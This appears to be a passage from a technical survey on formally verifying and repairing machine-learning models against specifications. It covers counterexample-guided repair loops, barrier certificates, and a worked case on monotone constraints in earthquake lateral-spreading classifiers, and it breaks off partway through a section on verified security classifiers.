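Output corrections have the widest guarantees because their proofs hardly depend on the model, but the correction has to run with every prediction. Editing the weights adds no extra step at prediction time, but guarantees over a large region of inputs are much harder to prove.

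### Is a corrected model still wrong inside?

Clamps and envelopes do not improve the model inside them. A violation is often one sign of a broader mistake, and a correction limited to the premise region leaves the rest of that mistake in place. On the foggy digits, for example, weight edits helped with unlisted images, but the lookup table did not. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a monotone envelope can keep the original model's biases.

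The usual reply is that a specification applies to the deployed system and restricts its outputs, not its weights. If $g$ is the deployed system, proving that $g$ meets the specification is enough. This fits Seshia and colleagues' advice to write specifications for whole systems. Editing the weights also doesn't ensure that a model is correct internally. For example, ProF's solver makes the smallest change that gives everyone in a group the same decision, and that decision may be wrong for all of them.

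Correcting a model's outputs is a convincing fix when the rule is the whole requirement. If a robot arm only has to stay within a safe range, a clamp makes it safe, however poor the network's other predictions are. The fix is weaker when the rule is one example of a wider expectation. If a model's risk score falls as debt rises, the lender has reason to doubt what the model has learned about debt in general. An envelope that stops the score from falling doesn't resolve that doubt, though recording how often it changes an output, and by how much, would at least preserve evidence of the problem. The guarantee also holds only while the correction is in place, so anyone who copies the network without it gets the original violations back.

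## Whether the loop ends, and what it returns

A model complies with the rule as soon as an engineer adds a clamp or envelope. A loop that changes the model itself may need many rounds, because each new model can break the rule somewhere else. Boetius and colleagues studied whether such a loop must end and how good its final model is. In each round of their main version, the loop fits the model to the counterexamples found so far and then searches for the worst violation.

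### What a finished loop returns

If the loop ends, no compliant model has a lower loss than the one it returns. Let $C$ be the set of models that satisfy the rule everywhere, and let $C_N$ be the set of models that satisfy it on the first $N$ counterexamples. Every model in $C$ is also in $C_N$. The fitting step picks the model $\theta_N$ with the lowest loss in $C_N$. If the search then finds no violation, $\theta_N$ is also in $C$. No model in $C_N$ has a lower loss than $\theta_N$, so no model in $C$ does either.

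The same sets show how the loss develops. Each new counterexample removes models from $C_N$ and adds none, so

$$J(\theta_0) \le J(\theta_1) \le J(\theta_2) \le \dots \le J^*$$

where $J^*$ is the lowest loss of any compliant model. An unfinished loop therefore still provides some information. If the training loss has risen by 10% after five rounds, every compliant model of this type has a loss at least 10% above the unconstrained minimum.

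This chain of inequalities requires the fitting step to find the true minimum each time. Neural network training usually finds a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The first result then holds in a weaker form, in which the final model is a local minimum among the compliant models. The loss may rise or fall between rounds, since training can reach a poor local minimum in one round and a better one in the next.

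### When the loop must end

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for some simple models and found counterexamples to any general guarantee:

| Model | Inputs the rule covers | Counterexample added each round | Must the loop end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | bounded region with flat sides | the worst | yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | box | the worst, taken at a corner | yes |
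| Neural network | bounded region | the worst | left open in 2023 |
| Neural network | unbounded region | the worst | no |
| Any model, even a linear one | bounded region | any violation | no |

The two positive results apply to rules that set a linear limit on the output. A linear function on a region with flat sides takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst violation is always at a corner. There are finitely many corners, and once one is on the list, later models satisfy the rule there. A box in five features has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 32 fixes.

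A single neuron isn't linear, but its output only rises or only falls as any one feature increases. At least one of its worst violations is therefore always at a corner of the region, as in a model with monotone constraints on every feature. This argument fails for a network with several neurons, because the worst violation can be anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change.

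If the input region is unbounded, the loop can keep moving away from a solution and never end. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, a network with a single adjustable number $t$ has the outputs $\max(0, -t)$ and $\max(0, t - x)$. The two must add up to at least 1 for every real $x$, and the loss is the first output. Any positive $t$ has zero loss, so the loop could start at $t = 1$. Both outputs are then zero at $x = 1$, which breaks the rule. Raising $t$ to 2 fixes this input, but the rule now fails at $x = 2$, and this repeats forever. Setting $t = -1$ would satisfy the rule for every $x$, but the loop never reaches it because its loss is 1, while a larger $t$ always satisfies the rule on the inputs found so far with a loss of 0.

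Specifications for real systems seldom cover unbounded inputs. The aircraft rule about a distant, slower intruder has no upper limit on distance, but the networks accept only a bounded range.

A similar argument works for tree ensembles, which are not in the table, if the engineer keeps all the splits and refits only the leaf values. The logit is constant in each box, so correcting one point corrects its whole box, and the next counterexample has to come from a different box. The loop must therefore end, even with arbitrary counterexamples, if each fit succeeds. The number of boxes limits the number of rounds only in theory, since Kumar's baseline model can have up to about 10¹¹ boxes. The guarantee no longer applies if the engineer retrains the trees from scratch, because that moves the thresholds.

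### A loop that never ends

The last row of the table rests on a very small example. The model is $f(x) = t - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, its output must never be negative, and the loss is $|t|$. Only $t \ge 1$ complies, so the best compliant model has $t = 1$. Suppose that the verifier returns the input $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$ in round $N$, which is a valid counterexample each time. The fitting step then raises $t$ just enough to bring the output at that input to zero:

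| Round | $t$ before the fix | Counterexample | Output there | Worst output (at $x = 1$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −0.167 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −0.083 | −0.833 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −0.050 | −0.750 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | −0.033 | −0.700 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | −0.0001 | −0.510 |

The value of $t$ approaches 1/2 but never exceeds it. If the verifier had returned the worst violation, at $x = 1$, the first fix would have set $t = 1$ and ended the loop.

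A safety margin also prevents this. Suppose the fitting step must bring the output at every listed counterexample to at least 0.1, while the search still looks for outputs below zero. Each fix then raises $t$ by more than 0.1, so the loop ends after at most ten fixes, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. The final $t$ lies between 1 and 1.1, so the margin may slightly increase the loss.

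The argument extends to neural networks on bounded inputs if the weights also stay within fixed limits. Let the margin be $\epsilon$, and let $L$ be a number such that moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ changes the satisfaction function $s$ by at most $L\delta$ at any input. If $\theta_N$ breaks the rule at $x$, then $s$ is negative there. Every later model has $s \ge \epsilon$ at the same input, so its weights are more than $\epsilon / L$ away from $\theta_N$. A bounded space has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop has to end.

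This guarantee assumes that every fitting step succeeds, and it allows an enormous number of rounds for a network with thousands of weights. The case in the table with no margin and no limits on the weights remains open. Still, Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in their network experiments, which may help explain why they never saw a loop run forever.

### Worst violations and quick ones in practice

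Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. To find the worst one, a verifier has to keep searching until it has ruled out anything worse. Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier to work in both ways and compared the resulting repairs:

| Networks | Cases | Repaired using worst violations | Repaired using first violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft avoidance | 34 | 82.5% | 100% |
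| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% |

Stopping early was also faster in most cases on the larger networks (aircraft and digit). Using the worst violations usually took fewer rounds, but the longer searches took more time than this saved. The median accuracy of the repaired networks differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. All the failures came from time limits or from fitting steps that could not remove the counterexamples, and no loop needed an unusually large number of rounds. The theoretical example depends on a verifier that keeps returning unhelpful inputs, which real verifiers apparently don't do.

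Falsifiers helped on some networks. On the digits, Boetius and colleagues used a falsifier similar to α,β-CROWN's. It was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. The fastest method in 70% of the digit cases was a loop that ran this falsifier until it found no more violations and only then ran the verifier. Using the verifier alone was fastest in 26%.

The same falsifier found almost no violations in the aircraft networks. SpecRepair's own falsifier did find them, about ten times faster than the verifier. The whole repair sped up by less, because using this falsifier sometimes led to more rounds and sometimes to a network that took longer to verify at the end.

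### Specifications that no model can meet

A loop may also fail because no model of the chosen type can satisfy the specification. For linear models, Boetius and colleagues could distinguish this from a failure of the method. They returned to Ouroboros's task of predicting a record's position in a database, but used straight lines instead of a network and set stricter limits on the error. A straight line's largest error over a range of keys is at one end of the range, so two checks per limit cover all the keys in between. The repair problem then has finitely many constraints, and a solver can find the best compliant line without a loop.

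They compared this exact method with two loops on 100 models:

| Method | Compliant, limit of 100 places | Compliant, limit of 150 places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Exact method | 72% | 97% |

The exact method fails only if no straight line meets the specification with a margin of 0.01, which guards against rounding errors. With the stricter limit, it failed on 28 of the 100 models, so those models had no compliant version. SpecRepair failed on 42, so about two thirds of its failures were unavoidable. It might have repaired some of the others with more rounds, because the experimenters stopped it after two and Ouroboros after five.

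Counterexamples can sometimes prove that a specification is impossible. For example, if the output of the earlier model $t - x$ must stay between −0.4 and 0.4, the input 0 requires $t \le 0.4$ and the input 1 requires $t \ge 0.6$, so no value of $t$ works. An exact solver would detect the contradiction once both inputs were on the list of counterexamples. Gradient-based training might instead settle near $t = 0.5$, which violates the specification at both inputs, and the engineer could not tell whether the specification was impossible or the training too short.

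The remedy is to change the rule or the model. Relaxing the limit from 100 to 150 places left only three of the 100 index models without a solution. In the small example, letting the slope vary would be enough, since $0.25 - 0.5x$ stays between −0.25 and 0.25. The lack of a solution cannot explain the violations in Kumar's models, because a constant negative logit satisfies all the rules.

### Loops that build safety certificates

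Researchers also use the loop to build certificates, which are functions whose properties prove something about a system such as a robot or a vehicle. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) finds it surprising that a formal verifier works so well, on so many problems, with an imprecise learner that sees only sampled states of the system.

A barrier certificate, for example, is a function $B$ that must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state. Wherever $B$ is zero, it must decrease as the system moves. The system therefore can't reach an unsafe state, because $B$ would have to rise through zero first.

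Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, report how many rounds the loop takes. They ran FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, on 13 systems with ten random starting networks each. The average per system ranged from 1.0 to 17.4 rounds, and each round can involve up to 1,000 passes through the training data. The number of dimensions alone did not determine the difficulty. One nine-dimensional system needed one round in every run, while an eight-dimensional one averaged 17.4 and failed in two of the ten runs. The starting weights also mattered. On a six-dimensional system, the average was 11.2 rounds with a standard deviation of 10.4.

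Kranzlmüller and colleagues' own method calculates the loss from bounds that hold over whole regions of states, so a loss of zero is already a proof and no separate verification step is needed. The method was faster than FOSSIL on 9 of the 13 systems. But the loss may never reach zero, so the process may still never end. In one test, their simplest network had not reached zero loss after 10,000 passes.

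The choice of counterexamples also matters here. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network $V$ to mark out a region of states where $V(x) \le 0$. Every state in the region must be safe, and the system's next state from there must also be in the region. A network that is positive everywhere meets both conditions but is useless, because its region is empty. Clement and colleagues therefore also measure the share of truly safe states that the region contains, which has the same role as accuracy in other applications.

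The usual falsifier finds violations one point at a time. Clement and colleagues instead label sampled states by whether they violate a condition, and train a group of decision trees to distinguish them. The trees divide the domain into boxes, and the method selects boxes that should together cover most of the violations. It samples points from these boxes and uses only those confirmed to be real counterexamples as new training examples. The verifier runs only when several training steps in a row have produced no new counterexamples.

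The table shows averages over three random starting networks. In each cell, the first figure is for single-point search and the second for boxes:

| System | Safe states in the region | Verifier calls | Total time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 96.9% / 97.4% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 219 / 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% / 94.6% | 1.3 / 1.0 | 5,793 / 1,287 |
| Model racing car | none in 150 minutes / 61.6% | – / 6.3 | – / 1,729 |
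| Pole on a cart | 45.9% / 45.0% | 4.7 / 2.0 | 8,326 / 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% / 69.9% | 9.0 / 7.0 | 7,955 / 1,732 |

Using boxes at least halved the total time on every system where both methods finished. The certified region was much larger for the robot arm, about the same size for three other systems, and slightly smaller for the pole on a cart. Clement and colleagues suggest the region was smaller there because boxes fit the curved edge of the violating region poorly. The averages are rough because each comes from only three runs, and the times for single-point search on the unicycle and the robot arm had standard deviations larger than their averages.

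Clement and colleagues also tested whether the boxes were necessary by instead drawing states at random and keeping those that violated a condition. On the pendulum, random drawing took 1,934 training steps, compared with 1,563 using the boxes. On the robot arm, random drawing produced no verified certificate in 5,000 steps, while using the boxes produced one after 2,129.

A loop can also produce a network that is hard to verify. According to Li and colleagues, counterexample-guided training of certificates typically needs specially designed starting weights, and the final network may not suit the verifier. In their drone example, a network trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify.

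### Reusing earlier checks

Verifiers normally start from scratch each time, even if they have just checked a similar problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this repeated work by recording conflicts. A conflict is a combination of on and off neurons that the verifier has shown cannot occur in a violation. If no input between 0 and 10 produces a violation with that combination, no input between 0 and 5 does either, so a later check of the smaller range can skip the combination. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

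The proof that recorded conflicts can be reused covers only later queries about the same network, with the same or a smaller input range and set of forbidden outputs. Changing the weights can make a combination recorded as a conflict possible, so the records are not valid in the next round of a repair loop. They are still useful within a round, for example when the verifier runs out of time and the engineer splits the input range into smaller pieces.

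Another approach stores proofs about the later layers. A template is a box of values at some intermediate layer for which the verifier has already proved that the final output is correct. If a new query's values at that layer all lie inside the box, the verifier can stop there. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, estimate the speed-up as

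$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,\frac{L - k}{L}}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the layer with the template and $\rho$ is the share of queries that fit inside it. The term $c$ is the cost of building and comparing templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. Take a network with seven layers, a template after the second layer and $c = 0.1$. If 60% of queries fit, verification is about 1.5 times faster. If only 10% fit, it is about 3% slower than without templates.

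Das and colleagues found that the share of queries that fit a template varies widely between networks and training methods. Their tool estimates this share from a small sample and skips templates when they are unlikely to help. On average, the tool was 1.13 times faster than earlier template methods.

Some results remain valid after a repair, depending on what it changes. A template depends only on the layers after it, so it remains valid if the engineer edits only earlier layers. If a repair changes only the last layer, as in the final step of ProF, the bounds for all earlier layers still hold. If every tree in an ensemble has passed the monotonicity check, only newly added trees need checking. After any change, the engineer can still use old counterexamples as a quick test before the full check, as in Ouroboros.

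### When to stop

For most neural networks there is no useful limit on the number of rounds, so an engineer should decide in advance when to stop. Several outcomes give a clear reason:

- The verifier has proved every specification for the current model. Proofs from earlier rounds don't count if the model has changed since in a way that could affect them.
- An exact solver has shown that no model of this type can satisfy the rules on all listed counterexamples. More rounds cannot help, so the specification or the type of model has to change.
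- The fitting step is exact and the loss is already higher than the application can tolerate. Every compliant model of this type will have at least that loss.
- The verifier keeps returning "unknown" and the falsifier finds nothing, so another round would have no new counterexample to work with.
- The time budget has run out. The result is then a model without a proof, and its record should say so. Clement and colleagues' procedure, for example, returns a network both when verification succeeds and when it reaches its limit on training steps.

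The size of the latest counterexample is a poor measure of progress. In the loop that never ends, it shrank from 0.167 to 0.0001 over 100 rounds while the worst violation stayed above 0.5. The worst violation is a better measure where a tool can calculate it, as Veritas does for tree ensembles. If the number of rounds depends strongly on the starting weights, as it did with FOSSIL, several short runs from different starting weights may work better than one long run.

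The last model is not necessarily the best one to keep, since a later round can make violations worse on inputs that are not on the list. An engineer who stops the loop before it produces a proof can keep the most accurate model so far and, if the rules allow it, add a clamp or an envelope. The combined system then has a proof of compliance.

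## One loop worked through on earthquake data

Kumar's loop ran for two rounds on a boosted tree ensemble and three on an explainable boosting machine (EBM), but every fix left at least one specification violated. The published counterexamples are detailed enough to work out why, and some support stronger conclusions than Kumar draws.

### The sites

In 2011 an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, made loose, wet soil under parts of the city behave like a liquid. Near a river bank or on a gentle slope, such ground can slide sideways, which engineers call lateral spreading. Durante and Rathje assembled observations of it for *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading* (2021). A site counts as spreading if remote sensing images show that the ground moved more than 0.3 m sideways. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines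 for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, count 3,055 sites that spread and 4,236 that did not. A model that always predicted no spreading would be right for 58% of these 7,291 sites, so a useful model has to be right more often than that.

Kumar trained on 5,832 sites and tested on the other 1,459. Some earlier models of the same sites used elevation in addition to the four features Kumar kept. The test sites come from the same city and the same earthquake as the training sites, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well the models would do elsewhere.

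Some of the distances are wrong. *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) describes a site that moved 0.388 m although the data place it 2.1 km from the river. The site lies along a small stream that the distance calculations left out.

### The four specifications

With $g$ for groundwater depth in metres, $\ell$ for distance in kilometres, $s$ for slope in per cent and $p$ for shaking in g, the specifications are:

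| | In words | In logic, for every site $x$ in the domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | No spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | $g > 5 \Rightarrow f(x) \le 0$ |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk | $p \le p' \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x')$, where $x'$ differs from $x$ only in shaking |
| C | No spreading far from an open edge under weak shaking | $(\ell > 2.5 \text{ and } p < 0.35) \Rightarrow f(x) \le 0$ |
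| D | The same as C, but only on nearly flat ground | $(s < 0.1 \text{ and } \ell > 2.5 \text{ and } p < 0.35) \Rightarrow f(x) \le 0$ |

B follows from soil mechanics, while the other three depend on thresholds that Kumar chose for Christchurch and would change for another place. Earlier research found that liquefied soil has a negligible effect at the surface when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, and Kumar set the limit for A at 5 m to be cautious. The 2.5 km threshold for C is more than the largest documented extent of spreading in Christchurch, and the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading was 0.37 g.

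C implies D, and Kumar included D only as a diagnostic. If a model violates C, checking D shows whether it still does so on flat ground, where there is even less reason for soil to move. The training data contain 4 sites that meet the premise of C and 1 that meets the premise of D, and none of them spread.

### Two rounds with boosted trees

The first model is the 82.5% accurate baseline, which violated all four specifications. Each of its trees is up to five questions deep. For B, Kumar reports that raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the logit by 0.15. The other counterexamples were single sites:

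| Specification | Groundwater (m) | Distance (km) | Slope (%) | Shaking (g) | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.001 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 0.37 | +0.065 |
| C | 1.73 | 2.501 | 0.05 | 0.33 | +0.169 |
| D | 1.72 | 2.501 | 0.05 | 0.33 | +0.169 |

The site in the second row has a slope of 0.05%, so it already refutes D as well as C. Its groundwater is shallow, which usually means a higher risk. Kumar attributes the violation to positive contributions that add up where data are sparse.

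The counterexample to A lies 1 mm below the 5 m limit, so Kumar repeated the check with limits from 3 to 6 m to see whether the failure was a borderline case. The model failed every time. The failure at 6 m implies the others, because a counterexample with groundwater deeper than 6 m also breaks the rule at every shallower limit. Kumar's domain ends at 6.05 m, so moving the limit could hardly have made the model pass.

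For the second round, Kumar retrained the trees with monotone constraints on three features, so that predicted risk could no longer rise with groundwater depth or distance, or fall as shaking increased. The solver proved that the new model satisfied B, but A, C and D still failed and accuracy dropped to 69.3%. Kumar also used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the training with a different tenth of the data held out each time. Accuracy averaged 83.2% without the constraints and 67.4% with them, so the loss was not specific to one split.

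The new counterexample to A is a site 11 m from an open edge, with groundwater at 5.014 m, a logit of +0.221 and shaking of 0.33 g, the weakest in the domain. Because the model's logit cannot fall as shaking rises, it must predict spreading at that site for every level of shaking in the domain. The same argument applies to sites closer to the edge. The constraints have made the model consistent, but they do not require deep groundwater to outweigh a nearby river bank.

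The model can learn little about this from the data either. In the slightly smaller dataset that Hsiao and colleagues used in 2024, only 117 of 6,505 sites had groundwater deeper than 3.70 m.

C and D survived for a similar reason. The logit could no longer rise with distance, but at a site with shallow groundwater it could start high enough to still be above zero at 2.5 km. The slope had no constraint.

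This fix lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points and satisfied one more specification. The constraints on depth and distance may account for some of the loss, and Kumar did not train the boosted trees with a constraint on shaking alone, so the loss due to B is unknown.

### Three rounds with an explainable boosting machine

An EBM's prediction is a sum of curves and surfaces, all of which engineers can plot to see how the model reached it. *InterpretML* (2019) describes training the model on one feature at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the features does not matter.

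Kumar did train an EBM with a constraint on shaking alone, which separates some of the costs. These are the solver's results for all five models that it checked:

| Model | Constrained features | Proved | Logit at the reported violation of A | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | none | none | +0.065 | 82.5% |
| Boosted trees | depth, distance, shaking | B | +0.221 | 69.3% |
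| EBM | none | none | +1.68 | 80.1% |
| EBM | shaking | B | +0.14 | 70.5% |
| EBM | all four | B, C, D | +0.012 | 67.2% |

The unconstrained EBM predicts spreading with 84% confidence at a site 5 m from an open edge where groundwater is 5 m deep. Its depth curve lowers the risk there, but the contributions from distance, slope and shaking are larger. The model also violates C at 2.52 km and D at 2.72 km, with logits of +0.13 and +0.03.

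Constraining the direction of shaking's effect led to a proof of B but lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. A, C and D still failed because constraining the direction doesn't limit the total.

Kumar then constrained all four features so that risk fell with groundwater depth and distance and rose with slope and shaking. Accuracy fell another 3.3 points, and the solver proved C and D. The constraints alone did not guarantee this result. They put the worst case for C at the shallowest groundwater and steepest slope, just beyond 2.5 km and just below 0.35 g, where this model's logit was zero or less. Another model trained with the same constraints would need its own check.

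A still failed at a site 3 m from an open edge, with groundwater at 5.003 m, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. Kumar calls this a thin margin because the logit was only +0.012. But the worst violation could be much larger, because the logit cannot fall as the slope increases to 10.5% and the shaking to 0.57 g. Kumar does not report the logit at those higher values.

The size of the worst violation matters because it determines how much accuracy an easy fix could lose. The fix is to subtract the same number from every logit, which does not affect B and makes A, C and D easier to satisfy. If the worst logit really were 0.012, subtracting slightly more than that would meet all the requirements and change only predictions that were almost undecided. If it were well above 1, the same fix could turn many correct predictions of spreading into wrong ones.

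Clamping outputs would also have produced a system that provably satisfies all four specifications. An engineer could take the EBM with only shaking constrained and replace positive logits with zero in the premise regions of A and C. This would enforce A and C, and therefore D. B would still hold, because the clamp for A depends only on depth and so treats all levels of shaking alike, while the clamp for C lowers outputs only where shaking is weak. Accuracy should stay near 70.5%, since so few sites lie in either region. Kumar mentions output clamping as a promising extension but did not try it.

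For comparison, the course notes *Classification* train a single decision tree on the same four features, with a maximum depth of three. It was right on 67.3% of 1,167 held-out sites, about the same as the fully constrained EBM. The four constraints removed more than half of the EBM's advantage over a constant prediction, which is right on 58% of sites.

### Why the constraint on shaking was expensive

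The EBM lost 12.9 points in total, and 9.6 of those came with the constraint on shaking. This is probably because the data do not follow B. Hsiao and colleagues found in 2024 that 17% of their training sites with shaking above 0.52 g spread, compared with 46% of those between 0.37 g and 0.375 g. Many of the strongly shaken sites were on higher ground and farther from the river. Kumar's models have no information about elevation, so an unconstrained model can use strong shaking as a sign of high ground, and the constraint prevents this.

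Soil type may be another missing factor. In their 2026 training data, Hsiao and colleagues found 35 sites with groundwater shallower than 1.2 m and shaking above 0.51 g, but only two had spread. They suspect that the soil at the others resists liquefaction. However, adding soil measurements to the 2024 model reduced its accuracy from 84.2% to 82.8%, and strong shaking still lowered the predicted risk.

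Some of the labels are also doubtful. Among training sites with shaking between 0.43 g and 0.47 g and an elevation above 3 m, 77% are labelled as spreading. According to Hsiao and colleagues, the New Zealand Geotechnical Database records minor liquefaction and no apparent lateral movement in this area. The labels came from images, while the database relied on cracks in the ground. If the database is right, a model that obeys B may lose accuracy on these sites because the labels are wrong.

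Rule B is about two sites that differ only in shaking. The data contain no such pairs, because strongly and weakly shaken sites also differ in elevation, soil and distance from the river. The rule can therefore be true even though a model that follows it fits these data worse.

The 2026 study by Hsiao and colleagues corrected an EBM by hand instead. Their model had elevation as a fifth feature. They replaced its curves for depth, distance and shaking with ones that move in only one direction, and changed the parts of three surfaces that differed most from physical expectations. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%, a loss of about 5 points. (Kumar puts the loss at about 10.)

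One site shows how making a model more physically realistic can make it less accurate. The site lies 90 m from the river, experienced shaking of 0.52 g and did not spread. The original EBM classified it correctly, but mainly because its surface for distance and shaking contributed −3.7, as if strong shaking near a river made spreading unlikely. After the edit, the same surface contributed +3.2 and the model misclassified the site.

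Hand editing lost about half as many points as Kumar's constraint on shaking, but it came without a proof. Hsiao and colleagues left the surface for elevation and shaking unchanged, although it had the largest average effect in the original model, so stronger shaking may still lower the predicted risk at some elevations. In their release notes for *Version 0.6.0* (2024), the developers of the EBM software also recommend making the curves monotone after training, although that version supports monotone constraints during training. Kumar did not compare the two approaches.

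### The 33 variants

To see whether other settings would avoid the loss, Kumar trained 24 sets of boosted trees and 9 EBMs. The boosted trees covered every combination of four depths and three tree counts, with and without the three constraints. The EBMs varied in how many surfaces they could use. Checking every specification on every model with the solver would have taken much longer, so Kumar compared the models on the 120 sampled site profiles, which test only B.

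| Family | Variants | Test accuracy | Profiles that satisfy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0% to 84.2% | 0 of 120 |
| Boosted trees, three constraints | 12 | 68.3% to 70.0% | 120 of 120 |
| EBM, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6% to 80.1% | 4 of 120 |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 4 | 67.9% to 70.5% | 120 of 120 |
| EBM, all four constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 120 of 120 |

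No variant that complies fully on the sampled profiles has accuracy above 70.5%, and no variant, compliant or not, has accuracy between 70.5% and 74.0%.

Kumar's summary includes the broader claim that no variant above 80% complies with the full specification set. This is also correct, because every model above 80% is unconstrained and every unconstrained family broke B on at least 116 profiles.

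The high compliance scores are less informative because they come from samples and cover only specification B. The solver checked five models, and none satisfied all four specifications, regardless of accuracy. It is unknown whether the other constrained variants comply with A, C and D.

The choice of compliance measure also affects which models are on the Pareto frontier. On the chart, the frontier consists of the most accurate unconstrained boosted trees (84.2%), the most accurate unconstrained EBM (80.1%) and the most accurate EBM with shaking constrained (70.5%). The fully constrained EBM is not on it because the 70.5% model has the same score for B and higher accuracy. If compliance were measured by the number of specifications proved, the fully constrained EBM would be on the frontier, since it has three proofs and no other model has more than one.

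Kumar concludes that a gap of 10 to 15 points between unconstrained and constrained models persists across model families and settings, but the published ranges contradict this for the weakest models. The least accurate unconstrained boosted-tree model reached 74.0% accuracy. Its constrained counterpart must have scored between 68.3% and 70.0%, so it lost at most 5.7 points. By the same reasoning, the least accurate unconstrained EBM lost at most 6.7 points when constrained.

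The gap is wider for the more accurate models because changing the settings helped only the unconstrained ones. The best unconstrained boosted trees were 10.2 points more accurate than the worst, compared with 1.7 points among the constrained ones. Most of the added accuracy apparently came from patterns that the constraints forbid. For the boosted trees, these could involve depth or distance as well as shaking.

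### When an explanation ranks the offending feature last

Engineers often inspect a model with SHAP, a method that divides one prediction into contributions from the features. It estimates how much the output changes when the value of a feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the values could become known. Kumar applied it to the site where the baseline trees predict spreading with 91% confidence although groundwater is 5.65 m deep:

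| Feature | Value | Contribution to the logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Together with a baseline of about −0.37, these contributions add up to the logit of +2.31. Groundwater depth ranks last, even though it is why the prediction breaks a rule. Kumar argues that an engineer would find the prediction reasonable because the site is close to an open edge, with strong shaking and a steep slope.

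SHAP describes the model correctly here. Deep groundwater lowers the predicted risk, as it should, but by far too little. Ranking features by the size of their contributions draws attention to those with a large influence, so it is badly suited to finding one whose influence is too weak. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes a different defect, proving that the Shapley values on which SHAP is based can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

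The example is less convincing evidence that an engineer would be misled, because 1.21 km is not close to an open edge. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* examined four areas along the Avon River in Christchurch and found that the movement extended 100 m to just over 600 m inland. An engineer who knew this would wonder why a distance of 1.21 km raised the risk more than anything else. The plot would then reveal a fault in the model, but not the violation of A.

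SHAP also did well on B. When plotted across many sites, the contribution of shaking drops sharply between 0.42 g and 0.52 g. A similar plot led Hsiao and colleagues to the problem in 2024, before anyone had run a solver on these models. Such plots can suggest rules that nobody had thought to write down, which a solver therefore could not have checked.

Kumar describes how the same solver can produce explanations with a guarantee. The method starts with all four features fixed at the site's values, then releases them one at a time and checks whether the prediction could change. A feature is fixed again if releasing it could change the prediction; otherwise it is unnecessary and stays free. The features that remain fixed are enough to guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. If groundwater depth were unnecessary at the site above, that would prove that the model predicts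 spreading there at every depth in the domain.

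## What compliance costs on other tasks

Monotone constraints lowered the accuracy of Kumar's models by about 13 points. On three computer security tasks, models proven to follow comparable rules lost less than 4 points and sometimes none. On colour photographs, the loss ranged from 9 points to more than 36, depending on how strict the rule was.

### Rules for classifiers under attack

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained models to detect Twitter accounts that send spam, spam links on Twitter, and websites that secretly use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency (cryptojacking). Attackers adapt to such models, so a good score on past data may not last. The specifications therefore cover every possible input, and most of them concern features that an attacker can change cheaply:

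- Monotonicity: for example, gaining followers must never make an account look more suspicious.
- Stability: changing one cheap feature, such as the share of tweets with links, moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- High confidence: if the model is at least 98% sure that something is malicious, changing one cheap feature cannot make it pass as harmless.
- Redundancy: the same holds if the attacker changes several cheap features from one group, such as the two that count tweets.
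- Small neighbourhood: small changes to all features at once have a limited effect on the score.

Market prices support some of these rules. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. A spammer is therefore unlikely to buy a short name just to evade detection, which is a reason for the rule that a shorter name must never raise the score.

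### Booster and fixer

The model is a list of clauses, each with conditions and a number that is added to the score when those conditions hold. In the cryptojacking task, for example, one clause subtracts 1.99 from the score if a website does not use WebAssembly (a technology for running fast code in a browser) and runs at most one web worker (a background task). The model classifies a website as malicious if its score is zero or more. Any tree ensemble can be written this way, with one clause per leaf, but the clauses do not have to form trees.

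Training alternates between a booster, which makes the model more accurate, and a fixer, which makes it comply:

1. The booster uses XGBoost to add a tree, ignoring the specifications.
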